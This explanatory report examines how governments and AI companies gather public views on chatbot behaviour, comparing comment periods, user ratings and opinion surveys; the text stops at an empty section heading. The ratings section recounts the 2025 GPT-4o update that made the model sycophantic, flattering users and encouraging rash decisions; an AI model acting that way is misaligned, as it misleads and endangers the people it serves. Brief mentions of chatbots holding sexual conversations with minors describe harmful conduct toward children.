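# Structured and unstructured ways of asking the public how AI should behave

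## What it means to ask the public how AI should behave

Companies that build AI systems, and governments that regulate them, increasingly ask ordinary people what those systems should and should not do. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer medical questions, discuss politics and keep people company, and someone has to decide how they should do so. Public input means the views of people who neither build nor regulate AI for a living. Some of it is open feedback, which anyone can send, either in any form they like or through a short web form. The rest comes from structured elicitation, in which an organiser decides in advance who answers, what they learn first, which questions they answer and how the answers are combined. Opinion surveys and citizens' assemblies are examples. Supporters of structured elicitation say that planning gives decision-makers a clearer mandate,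 meaning public support for a course of action that is clear enough to act on and to cite as a justification.

### Who decides now

One question about how AI should behave is whether a chatbot may play a user's romantic partner. As of late 2026, the answer depends on the company, the user's age and where the user lives.

Developers decide most of how their AI behaves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* keeps relationship personas off by default but lets an operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) turn them on, for instance in a companionship app. The operator may not have Claude claim to be human to someone who sincerely asks. OpenAI (2025) set ChatGPT's default tone closer to a colleague's than to a close friend's, and users can change it by asking or by writing casually.

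OpenAI sets stricter rules for teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which OpenAI had shown in draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. It also described safeguards that make the model take extra care with romantic roleplay. OpenAI tightened the rules in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, the model should now avoid romantic language with teenagers altogether, and should not call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. An OpenAI employee told Fortune (2026) that staff arrived at the restrictions by listing hypothetical cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. The rules also apply to some people who never give their age, because OpenAI automatically places anyone its system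 estimates to be under 18 in the teen version, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to generate erotica, but in March 2026 the company put the plan on indefinite hold. OpenAI said it was shifting its focus to other products. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, also reported unease among some executives and investors.

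Officials also decide how AI should behave, mostly through law. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids operators to give minors a chatbot whose outputs state or imply a personal relationship with the user, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Adults in New York may still use such chatbots. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* describes an earlier state law that covers romantic companion chatbots and requires operators to remind users at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. According to The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, California's law of September 2026 requires companion chatbots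 open to children to stop by default after one hour of continuous use and two hours in a day, and only a parent can lift the limit. Officials can also set rules as buyers, since an agency that buys a chatbot for schools can write rules of conduct into the contract.

Very few people take part in most decisions about how AI should behave. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, cites press reports about Meta's internal chatbot guidelines as a reminder that a small group often sets the rules for everyone else in private. The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* reports that leaked Meta documents showed the company's chatbots could hold romantic or sexual conversations with minors. Legislators have a better claim than company staff to act for the public because voters chose them. But an election covers dozens of issues at once, so elected officials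 cannot tell from the results what voters think about chatbots that flatter teenagers.

### How a written rule reaches a model

OpenAI and Anthropic publish behaviour documents, which describe how their models should act. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, gives every rule a level of authority, from root rules that nobody can override to guidelines that a user can shift just by changing tone. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a short list of absolute prohibitions, and otherwise explains the company's reasons and leaves much to the model's judgment. Revising either document doesn't change a model until the developer trains it on the new text. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its text to produce synthetic training data and to rank possible responses; training then makes the preferred kind of response more likely. *Inside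 our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company then tests models on sample scenarios that cover as many of the document's provisions as possible. Training can lag behind the text or teach something unintended, and it can't cover every situation that users create. So if the public persuades a developer to rewrite a rule, the model's behaviour will follow the new rule only approximately.

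These documents also change often. OpenAI aims to describe behaviour up to about three months before its models show it. Its *Model Release Notes* record a revision in August 2026 that covers relational interactions with teenagers. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final wording. At Anthropic, Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution.

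Outsiders can read both texts, though not with equal ease. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for human readers, while Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude and warns that the document favours precision over accessibility. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that if the company thinks the public will find the document inaccessible, it should have produced a version the public can use. This matters to anyone consulting the public on such a text, because few people can give a useful opinion on rules they don't understand.

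### Five choices behind every method

Anyone who sets out to learn what the public thinks about romantic chatbots makes five choices, deliberately or by default.

The organiser first has to decide whom to ask. An open invitation brings in people who care a great deal or have time to spare, such as parents of a child who came to harm or users attached to a chatbot companion. This self-selection leaves everyone else under-represented. The usual remedy is a representative sample, a group chosen or weighted to match a population on traits such as age, sex and education. Someone still has to choose the population. Adults in New York, ChatGPT users worldwide and teenagers themselves could well disagree about rules for teenagers, which apply only to the last group.

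Methods also differ in how much they tell people. A respondent may read one sentence and answer at once, or may first deliberate, which means receiving balanced information and weighing reasons for and against. The opinion a person holds after deliberating is a considered judgment, as opposed to a first reaction.

The form of the answer limits what anyone can learn from it. In a letter, people can give reasons, exceptions and personal stories, but the views in a thousand letters are hard to tally. Ticked boxes are easy to tally but don't show why people chose them.

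The way answers are combined can change the result. Staff may read everything and write a summary, in which case much depends on the staff. A survey reports percentages, so the more popular view comes out ahead. Some software sorts people who voted alike on many statements into opinion groups, then looks for bridging statements, which have support in every group. With the same votes, majority rule might produce a ban on romantic chatbots, while a search for bridging statements might produce only a duty to disclose that the partner is a machine.

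The last choice is what the decision-maker promises to do with the result. They can promise nothing, promise a written reply, or commit to adopting whatever meets some threshold. People have less reason to spend a weekend on a question if nobody has promised to read the answer.

The table places six common methods on these five choices. The entries describe typical practice, and individual exercises depart from it.

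| Method | Who is asked | What they are told | Form of the answer | How answers are combined | What the decision-maker promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment period | Whoever chooses to write | A draft rule or a notice, sometimes with questions | Free text of any length | Staff read, sort and summarise | To consider the comments, often as a legal duty |
| Opinion survey | A representative sample, or a panel weighted to resemble one | Little beyond the question itself | A choice among fixed options | Weighted percentages | Usually nothing |
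| Ranking task | A recruited panel | A user's request and several possible model answers | An order from best to worst, sometimes with reasons | Average ranks or scores, which the developer can compare with its rules | Varies; at most a review of the rules |
| Deliberative poll | A representative sample, usually with a control group that does not deliberate | Balanced briefing, small-group discussion, questions to experts | The same questionnaire before and after | Percentages, and the change between the two rounds | Usually to receive the results |
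| Citizens' assembly | A group chosen by lot | Several days of evidence and discussion | Recommendations that members write | Votes among members, often with a threshold | Often a formal reply |
| Statement-voting | An open link or a recruited sample | A short introduction and other participants' statements | Agree, disagree or pass, plus statements of one's own | Software finds opinion groups and bridging statements | Varies |

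Structure is a matter of degree. A comment notice with twelve numbered questions fixes part of the form of the answers but doesn't control who replies. A poll on a news site fixes the answers completely but does nothing about self-selection. Statement-voting through an open link combines loose recruitment with a strict rule for counting. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic had about 1,000 people vote on principles for a chatbot. That project controlled recruitment more tightly and let participants supply their own statements.

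An organisation can use structured and unstructured methods at the same time. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) ends with a link for readers to send feedback, and also describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The pilots gave people a set task, which the feedback link did not, but they were weaker in their choice of whom to ask, and OpenAI acknowledged that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Early findings influenced some changes to the Model Spec, and a later OpenAI programme, in which people ranked model answers in 2025, put more of the plan in place.

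Structure describes how much the organiser decided in advance, so the quality of the result has to be measured separately. An organiser who fixes all five choices but asks a loaded question has run a highly structured exercise and learned very little.

### What would count as a clear mandate

Suppose an official or a developer wants to defend a rule on romantic chatbots by pointing to what the public wants. Four tests capture whether the public input is good enough for that:

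1. The decision-maker knows whose view it is.
2. It shows what people want when two goods conflict.
3. It is specific enough to act on.
4. It would come back much the same if someone asked again with other wording or more information.

The first test concerns knowledge, and passing it doesn't require a sample of the whole nation. Two hundred letters from school counsellors can pass if the official presents them as the view of the counsellors who wrote them, but not if somebody cites them as the view of the public.

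Most people want chatbots to be both safe and respectful of users' freedom, but input that records only this doesn't help a developer decide what to do when the two conflict. For example, an adult who finds comfort in a chatbot partner may also be growing dependent on it. In its teen principles, OpenAI does choose, putting safety first even where it may conflict with other goals. OpenAI also wants the Model Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". It seems reasonable to expect the same of public input that is supposed to justify a rule.

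The third test also has a counterpart in that guidance. A reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic request that another reader would recognise as clearly inside or outside the rule. "Chatbots should not be creepy" fails this test, while "A chatbot should not tell a user under 18 that it loves them" passes. Even statutes have trouble meeting it. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that, according to Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, several categories in the New York law are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, the law bans chatbots from implying a professional relationship, but it is not obvious whether a chatbot that coaches a 15-year-old through algebra has implied one. Public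 input can hardly be expected to be as detailed as a statute, but it has to narrow the options.

The fourth test is the hardest to meet and to check. AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reported that, at the signing, Hochul spoke of chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". A pollster who borrowed that phrase might get a different answer from one who asked about interactive romantic fiction, though both questions could describe the same product. If the result depends on the phrase, a decision-maker who cites it is citing an effect of the wording. People may also reasonably change their minds after learning more, but their first answer was still a poor basis for a lasting rule. An opinion passes the test if people have already considered the main facts and counter-arguments, or would still hold it after considering them.

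The four tests assess only whether a decision-maker is entitled to say "the public wants this." A rule that passes all four can still be wrong, because a well-informed majority can want something unjust, and a legislature or a company may have good grounds to refuse it.

This report examines the claim that planned elicitation passes these tests better than open feedback does. Siu, who has organised hundreds of deliberative polls, is certain that they leave people better informed and better able to weigh trade-offs, which bears on the second and fourth tests. She is not neutral, since she is also associate director of the Stanford laboratory that runs such polls with technology companies. Planning also helps with the first test, because an organiser who chose the participants knows who they are. But whoever writes the questions and the briefing decides which conflicts people get to weigh,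 while a parent with an open comment box can raise a danger that no planner had thought to ask about.

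## Comment periods, feedback forms and user ratings

Governments gather open feedback mainly through comment periods, in which an agency publishes a proposal or a list of questions and anyone can write in before a deadline. AI companies gather it through feedback forms and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's answers.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before making it final. Most consultations on AI start before officials have drafted any rule, so people respond to questions or a discussion paper.

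Most of the examples here come from six of these consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three of them, which were calls for comment in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The American one asked about open model weights, the downloadable files that let anyone run an AI model on their own computers. The other three consultations are larger and more recent. The figures for the US AI Action Plan come from *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by IFP, a Washington think tank. Those for Britain come from the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and those for Canada come from *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary by ISED, the department that ran the consultation.

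| Consultation | Year | Responses | Who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: responsible AI | 2023 | 510 | Of the 447 published, 36% individuals and 24% firms |
| United States: open model weights | 2024 | 326 | 74% individuals, 9% firms |
| Colombia: roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | 2024 | 73 | 58% academics, 25% private sector |
| United Kingdom: copyright and AI | 2024–25 | 11,520 | Mostly right holders and the creative industries |
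| United States: AI Action Plan | 2025 | 10,068 | 93% individuals |
| Canada: national AI strategy | 2025 | Over 11,300 | 83% individuals |

### From notice to response

A comment period begins with a notice, which most people never see. For its request for comment on open model weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, published a notice in the government's official journal, and the agency's head announced the call at think tanks in Washington. Aaronson and Moreno found little other outreach. Colombia's science ministry kept its form open for nine days and posted about it on social media with only five days left. Australia did better, allowing nine weeks and holding a series of roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. Canada drew a far larger response in a 30-day "sprint", but Scassa objected in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*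 that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and anyone with a full workload.

The notice comes with some background material. NTIA supplied definitions and nine main questions, split into 52 sub-questions. Most people answered only a few, and some seemed confused. Colombia's ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia published a discussion paper, but it assumed some familiarity with AI governance. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three countries gave the public enough background to make informed comments.

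NTIA received roughly one submission for every million Americans, and Australia received one for every 50,000 or so Australians. Aaronson and Moreno argue that the people who answer such calls tend to be policy insiders, who already have ways to reach officials. Academics did send most of the replies in Colombia, but Aaronson and Moreno's own count for NTIA fits their argument less well. Three-quarters of the NTIA submissions came from individuals, and a third of those individuals withheld their names, some giving only an occupation such as "artist". These individuals may well have had a stake in open models, but they don't look much like lobbyists.

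Officials have to condense all these responses into something a minister can read. The British government promised that a human would read every response without the help of AI, and about 80 officials did the work. According to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), they recorded the themes and overall sentiment in the answers to each question, which also let them see which policies people supported together. Canadian officials instead built a system around four language models, which sorted 64,600 answers to 26 questions into themes. Staff checked the results at several stages, then paraphrased or copied some of the models' output into the published summary.

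The Canadian summary didn't say how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* tried to fill the gap by counting keywords, and found language about economic growth in 35% of entries and about ethical harms in 32%. These percentages only measure how many entries mentioned a topic, because a keyword count can't distinguish someone who fears for their privacy from someone who thinks privacy rules have gone too far. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) made a related complaint about the government's summary of separate reports from Canada's expert task force. Using his own AI summaries as a check, he argued that the government's version made sharp disagreements over regulation look like agreement.

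Sorting also determines whose comments get read closely. IFP described more than 90% of the individual submissions on the AI Action Plan as extremely short, negative and without substance, and identified 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain real policy ideas. *AI in every home*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the final plan with the 755 submissions that did not come from individuals. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 American consultations on AI. It kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments, mainly by dropping short ones, and individuals had sent about 80% of those short comments. All three groups had sensible reasons, and none of them was making policy. Still, a short, angry comment from an individual is unlikely to get much analysis.

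The last step in a consultation is the government's response to the comments. Colombia's ministry published its final roadmap six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. NTIA acknowledged in its report that it had asked for comments but, by Aaronson and Moreno's account, did not show what difference they had made. Australia published an interim response that matched public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design guardrails for AI, and it took up suggestions from a software company, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno nonetheless judge that none of the three governments was responsive. That verdict looks fair for Colombia on their evidence, but it looks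 harsh for Australia and is unproven for the United States, since an agency can learn from comments without crediting them.

The British consultation had the clearest effect on policy. Of the four options it offered, the government preferred letting AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Only 3% of online survey respondents chose that option, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. In March 2026 the government abandoned its preferred option, citing the strength of feeling in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and the speed of change in the AI sector. It did not adopt the licensing rule either. It found no consensus on how to meet its objectives and said it would gather more evidence.

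The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. IAPP found that the plan met several common requests from organisations, such as investment in AI education and in energy for data centres. But about 95% of submissions from individuals concerned copyright, which the plan left out. It also included no proposal for a federal privacy law and almost nothing on guardrails for high-risk uses, though many organisations had requested both.

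Canada launched its AI strategy in June 2026. In *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office described the strategy as built on extensive national consultations. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) noted that the strategy specified little about privacy or regulation. The government published the consultation responses but didn't explain how it weighed them, so outsiders can't trace any response to a decision.

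### Why more comments do not cure self-selection

The main weakness of a comment period is that respondents select themselves, not that there are too few of them. A random sample of 1,000 people can describe a large country fairly well, while 11,520 self-selected responses may not describe it at all.

In a hypothetical population of one million, 30% think the law should ban romantic chatbots. They care about the issue, and 0.2% of them send a comment. Everyone else is less interested, and 0.02% of them comment.

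- Of the 300,000 people who want a ban, 0.2% comment, which makes 600 comments.
- Of the 700,000 who do not, 0.02% comment, which makes 140.

Suppose an agency receives 740 comments, and 600 of them, or 81%, call for a ban that 30% of the population wants. If the agency advertises widely and everyone becomes ten times as likely to write, 6,000 of 7,400 comments call for the ban, which is still 81%. A larger sample reduces sampling error, the random variation in who ends up in it, but this distortion arises because people who want the ban are more likely to comment than people who don't, and the ratio between those two rates hasn't changed.

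More generally, if a share *p* of the population holds a view, and those people are *k* times as likely to comment as everyone else, their share of the comments is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). In the example, *p* is 0.3 and *k* is 10. An official who knew *k* could calculate *p*, but *k* can't be determined from the comments alone. The same 81% could come from a population in which 46% hold the view and are five times as likely to comment, or one in which 81% hold it and both sides are equally likely to comment.

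Applied to the British result, the formula implies that the 88% could have come from a minority of the public only if supporters of compulsory licensing were more than about seven times as likely to respond as everyone else. It is easy to believe that illustrators and musicians who think AI companies have taken their work were that much more likely to respond. Most of the public may also agree with them, but nobody can tell from the responses. The government itself attributed the result partly to the large turnout from creators.

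Pollsters correct some imbalances by weighting, or counting responses from under-represented groups more heavily. That is hard to do with comments. In Canada, only 3,146 of more than 11,300 respondents gave their age group, and 5% of those were 65 or older. Even with complete records, weighting by age would not have solved the problem, because a 70-year-old who writes to a ministry about AI probably differs from most other 70-year-olds in the opinions the ministry wants to measure.

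### Campaigns and AI-written comments

An organised campaign widens the gap further. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), which assembles 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies since 2016, describes how these campaigns usually work. An advocacy group or industry coalition hands out a template, and thousands of people submit it with little or no change. A 2017 proceeding on internet rules drew about 25 million comments, many of them from campaigns. In the British copyright consultation, more than 3,000 responses drew on templates. If a campaign doubled the rate at which supporters of the chatbot ban wrote in, the agency would get 1,200 comments for the ban and 140 against, and the extra comments would increase the error by raising apparent support from 81% to 90%.

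Officials and researchers often group identical comments together or set them aside, which prevents a campaign from dominating the results. Officials learn nothing new from a template after the first copy, and the copies are poor evidence of how many people agree with it. But discounting them can also mean discounting sincere views. A session musician who signs a template because she has no time to write a legal argument still holds the view she signed.

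AI makes such comments harder to spot because it can word each message differently. The best-documented recent case concerns air pollution rather than AI policy. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted seven to five against a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 opposing comments came from CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was faked. It is unknown whether the messages changed any member's vote, but the narrow margin makes the question more important.

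AI also affects comments from sincere people who only want help with drafting. Spangher and colleagues gave language models real proposals from 558 federal dockets (the files for individual rulemakings) and compared the models' feedback with human comments. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a point that some human had made about the same rule. Feedback from GPT-5-mini, one of the models, hardly ever drew on personal experience. About 5% of the models' claims opposed the proposal outright, compared with 30% of human claims. Most models' feedback agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labour unions.

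The newest model in the test, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and the models had no real person's complaint to work from. A chatbot would probably write a more pointed draft for someone who told it exactly what went wrong at her workplace. If she just pastes in the rule and asks for a comment, she may send the agency a polite request for procedural changes that she never wanted. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, so software may both write an objection and summarise it.

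### How ratings reach a chatbot

AI companies have their own version of the comment period, with no closing date. A feedback form, like the one OpenAI links to from its Model Spec, works much like a letter to an agency, in that staff read what people send and may change a rule. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can affect a model more directly, because a developer can use them in training.

OpenAI has explained that during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers to sample requests and the company's software scores them with a set of reward signals. Some signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether people are likely to approve. Training then favours the high-scoring answers. The resulting behaviour depends on which signals the company includes and how it weights them. If the company uses past user ratings as a signal, the people who gave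 them also influence how the model treats users who never rated anything.

That went wrong in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update on Friday 25 April and soon found that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

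In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not measure the effect of the ratings separately, so the episode is evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but not that they were the only cause in this case.

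Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the favourable results from evaluations and users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

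Self-selection explains only part of this failure. A rating records whether one person liked one answer when they read it. A user whose chatbot praises a reckless business plan has good reason to click thumbs-up, and is unlikely to go back and change the rating after losing the money. OpenAI conceded in an earlier post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Even if every user had rated every answer, the company would have learned what people enjoy hearing, not how they think a chatbot should behave.

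A person's ratings can differ from their views on how AI should behave. A man who is attached to a chatbot partner may rate every affectionate reply highly and still believe that the company should not offer such a partner to his 15-year-old daughter. The rating buttons don't let him express that belief, but a written complaint would.

### What open feedback does well

Comments are unreliable as votes, for the reasons above, but they can be excellent evidence. An engineer who spots an error in a draft rule is right whether or not anyone agrees with her, and self-selection helps officials when the people who volunteer are the ones who know the subject.

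Spangher and colleagues used a language model to classify public comments on proposed rules and found specialised knowledge in about 30% of them, and in nearly 10% of those from individuals. Among comments on provisions that an agency later modified, about 11% contained wording that went directly into the final rule. The figure was 26% among comments that matched newly added provisions. Both figures exclude comments on anything the agencies did not change. A language model also made these judgments, though human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of its direct matches. However, Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

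Tran and colleagues found that, among the longer comments on AI they kept, submissions from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business submissions of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as much research. Citation counts are a weak measure of source quality, and about 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Companies also have other ways to persuade officials, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. Still, a comment period lets a university laboratory or a small charity put its evidence in front of a regulator without a lobbyist.

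Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) point out in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* that workers and members of the public have information that regulators need about how AI affects different parts of society. For example, a teacher may be the first to notice that pupils have begun to confide in a homework chatbot, and she can report it the same evening.

The GPT-4o episode also illustrates this advantage. User ratings had helped push the model towards flattery. OpenAI's evaluations missed the problem because nobody had built a test for it, and the users in the comparison test had seemed pleased. User feedback after the release helped staff to see what had happened. It was among the signals that the company monitored over the weekend, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving.

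People who write freely can also reject the organiser's framing. Canada's 26 questions focused heavily on growth, and one was about what support would make the country's AI champions "own the podium". None was about energy or water use. Respondents raised AI's environmental footprint anyway, and BetaKit found language about environmental harms in 27% of entries, although this count may include a few stray phrases such as "business environment". In Britain, several respondents chose none of the government's four options and instead proposed a narrower exception for activities such as research. They could not have proposed this in a survey that offered only the four options.

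Comment periods also let affected people be heard, however few they are. If a rule would harm 500 people in a population of one million, a random sample of 1,000 will probably include none of them, but all 500 can submit comments. The opportunity is worth less when people doubt that their comments will change anything, and many do. Aaronson and Moreno cite OECD research in which only 32% of people across member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt views from a public consultation. The British promise that a human would read every response partly addressed that doubt.

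Organisers can still ignore issues they didn't ask about, as the White House did with thousands of submissions on copyright, but people can raise those issues anyway or take them to another forum. Human rights groups and others objected to the short deadline of Canada's consultation and to the industry slant they saw in its task force. Their open letter led to a rival public consultation, which published its own responses.

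## Opinion surveys with fixed questions

In an opinion survey, unlike a comment period, the organiser decides who takes part, and everyone answers the same questions.

### From panel to percentage

Most online surveys draw on a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer questions. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, usually for a small reward. For a probability panel, the pollster picks addresses or phone numbers at random and invites the people it reaches. This costs more but stops enthusiasts from signing themselves up.

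The pollster then sets quotas, such as a number of women over 65, and stops admitting people to a group once it is full. Weighting corrects for groups that still end up too small. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of a sample, and 60% of them want to ban romantic chatbots, compared with 30% of everyone else. Support for a ban is 33% in the raw sample. If the pollster counts each older respondent twice and each younger one as 0.89 of a person, support rises to 36%, the true figure for that population. Real weights can vary much more. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels, they ranged from 0.13 to 2.36, so one respondent could count for as much as 18 others.

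Fixed questions are of little use without a sampling plan. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared AI practitioners with the public using a questionnaire they shared through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site. Among the 212 members of the public they analysed, 90% opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work without consent. That is close to the 88% who wanted compulsory licensing in the British copyright consultation, but respondents selected themselves in both cases, which makes the figures weaker evidence of what the public thinks.

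Pollsters spend the rest of their effort on question design. Pew Research Center's routine precautions in the questionnaire for *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) included reversing the order of the answers for some respondents, since people may favour whatever they read first. Pew also shuffled the items in lists and offered "not sure" as a separate last option on most opinion questions. Surveys in several countries need even more work. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, point out that a question people find easy in one country may confuse them in another, because awareness of AI varies so much.

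### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error describes how far a percentage might be off because the pollster happened to draw one random sample and not another. The usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if a pollster drew many random samples, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure.

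If 30% of 1,000 respondents want to ban romantic chatbots, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0145, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.028. The margin of error is therefore about ±2.8 points, or a range of roughly 27% to 33%. The formula leaves out the size of the country because it makes almost no difference for any large population. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

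Weighting widens the true margin of error, because a result that depends heavily on a few respondents is less stable. Statisticians express this as a design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-panel survey of 1,330 American adults, had a design effect of 1.68. For a result of 50%, the simple formula gives a margin of ±2.7 points, and the design effect raises it to about ±3.5.

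The margin of error formula assumes a random sample. It doesn't account for people who never join panels or who ignore the invitation, and the Maryland survey had a response rate of 7.9%. It also doesn't account for careless answers or for misunderstood or slanted questions. Fox News acknowledges in the small print of an AI poll that wording and question order can influence results, in addition to sampling error. For a survey with thousands of respondents, these other errors are probably much larger than the published margin of error.

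### The Anthropic Public Record

In June 2026, Anthropic published one of the largest surveys on AI so far, the first wave of a series called the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. It ran 52 parallel samples, one for each US state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, each with quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity.

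The national margin of error is ±0.6 points. The formula for a simple random sample would give ±0.43, and the difference is about what one would expect if Anthropic allowed for weighting. If so, its 52,000 respondents give roughly the same precision as a simple random sample of 27,000, which is still far more than most pollsters have. The state results are less precise, with margins as large as ±9.1 points in Wyoming.

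The main findings were these:

- 64% were worried about AI taking jobs, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation.
- 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities.
- 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.
- 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.
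- Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth.

Anthropic warns against comparing its figures for Americans' hopes and fears, such as the 48% who hope for cures and the 64% who fear for their jobs, because it collected the two sets differently. For hopes, people picked three items from a list of 17, so the average item could not score above 18%, even if everyone hoped for all 17. For fears, people rated each of 20 harms on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted everyone who chose anything above the lowest point as worried. A respondent could therefore be counted as worried about all 20, and mild worry counted as much as dread. If Anthropic had asked people to rate their hopes and pick three fears, hope for cures might well have scored higher than fear for jobs.

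The survey's size can't correct for bias in who joins the panel. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used AI. If YouGov's online panel contains too many AI users, the national figure of 64% is too low, and weighting by age, gender, education and race would only partly correct it. Other errors could make the figure too high.

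The survey offers little guidance to a developer deciding how a model should behave, because most of its questions concern governments, companies and the economy. The list of hopes comes closest to addressing romantic chatbots, and therapy and reducing loneliness ranked lowest on it. But a respondent whose top three hopes concern cancer, disability and scientific progress could still want a chatbot to comfort a widower.

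It is similarly unclear how a developer should respond to the 56% who fear dependency. It could have its model give pupils hints instead of answers, have the model remind users to take breaks, or leave the matter to schools. The results don't support one of these over the others. Only about a fifth of the people who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. A rule against heavy reliance would therefore most affect people who mostly hadn't expressed this worry.

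Public support for liability is more useful to legislators, though they too would have to decide which harms should count and who should pay. A survey can be more specific. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026), more than 500 Utah voters considered fines for AI companies in five scenarios. Most supported fines in four of them, and support was especially strong where AI harmed children or caused a catastrophe. The institute campaigns for AI safeguards, but its questions did distinguish between harms.

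### Answers without settled opinions

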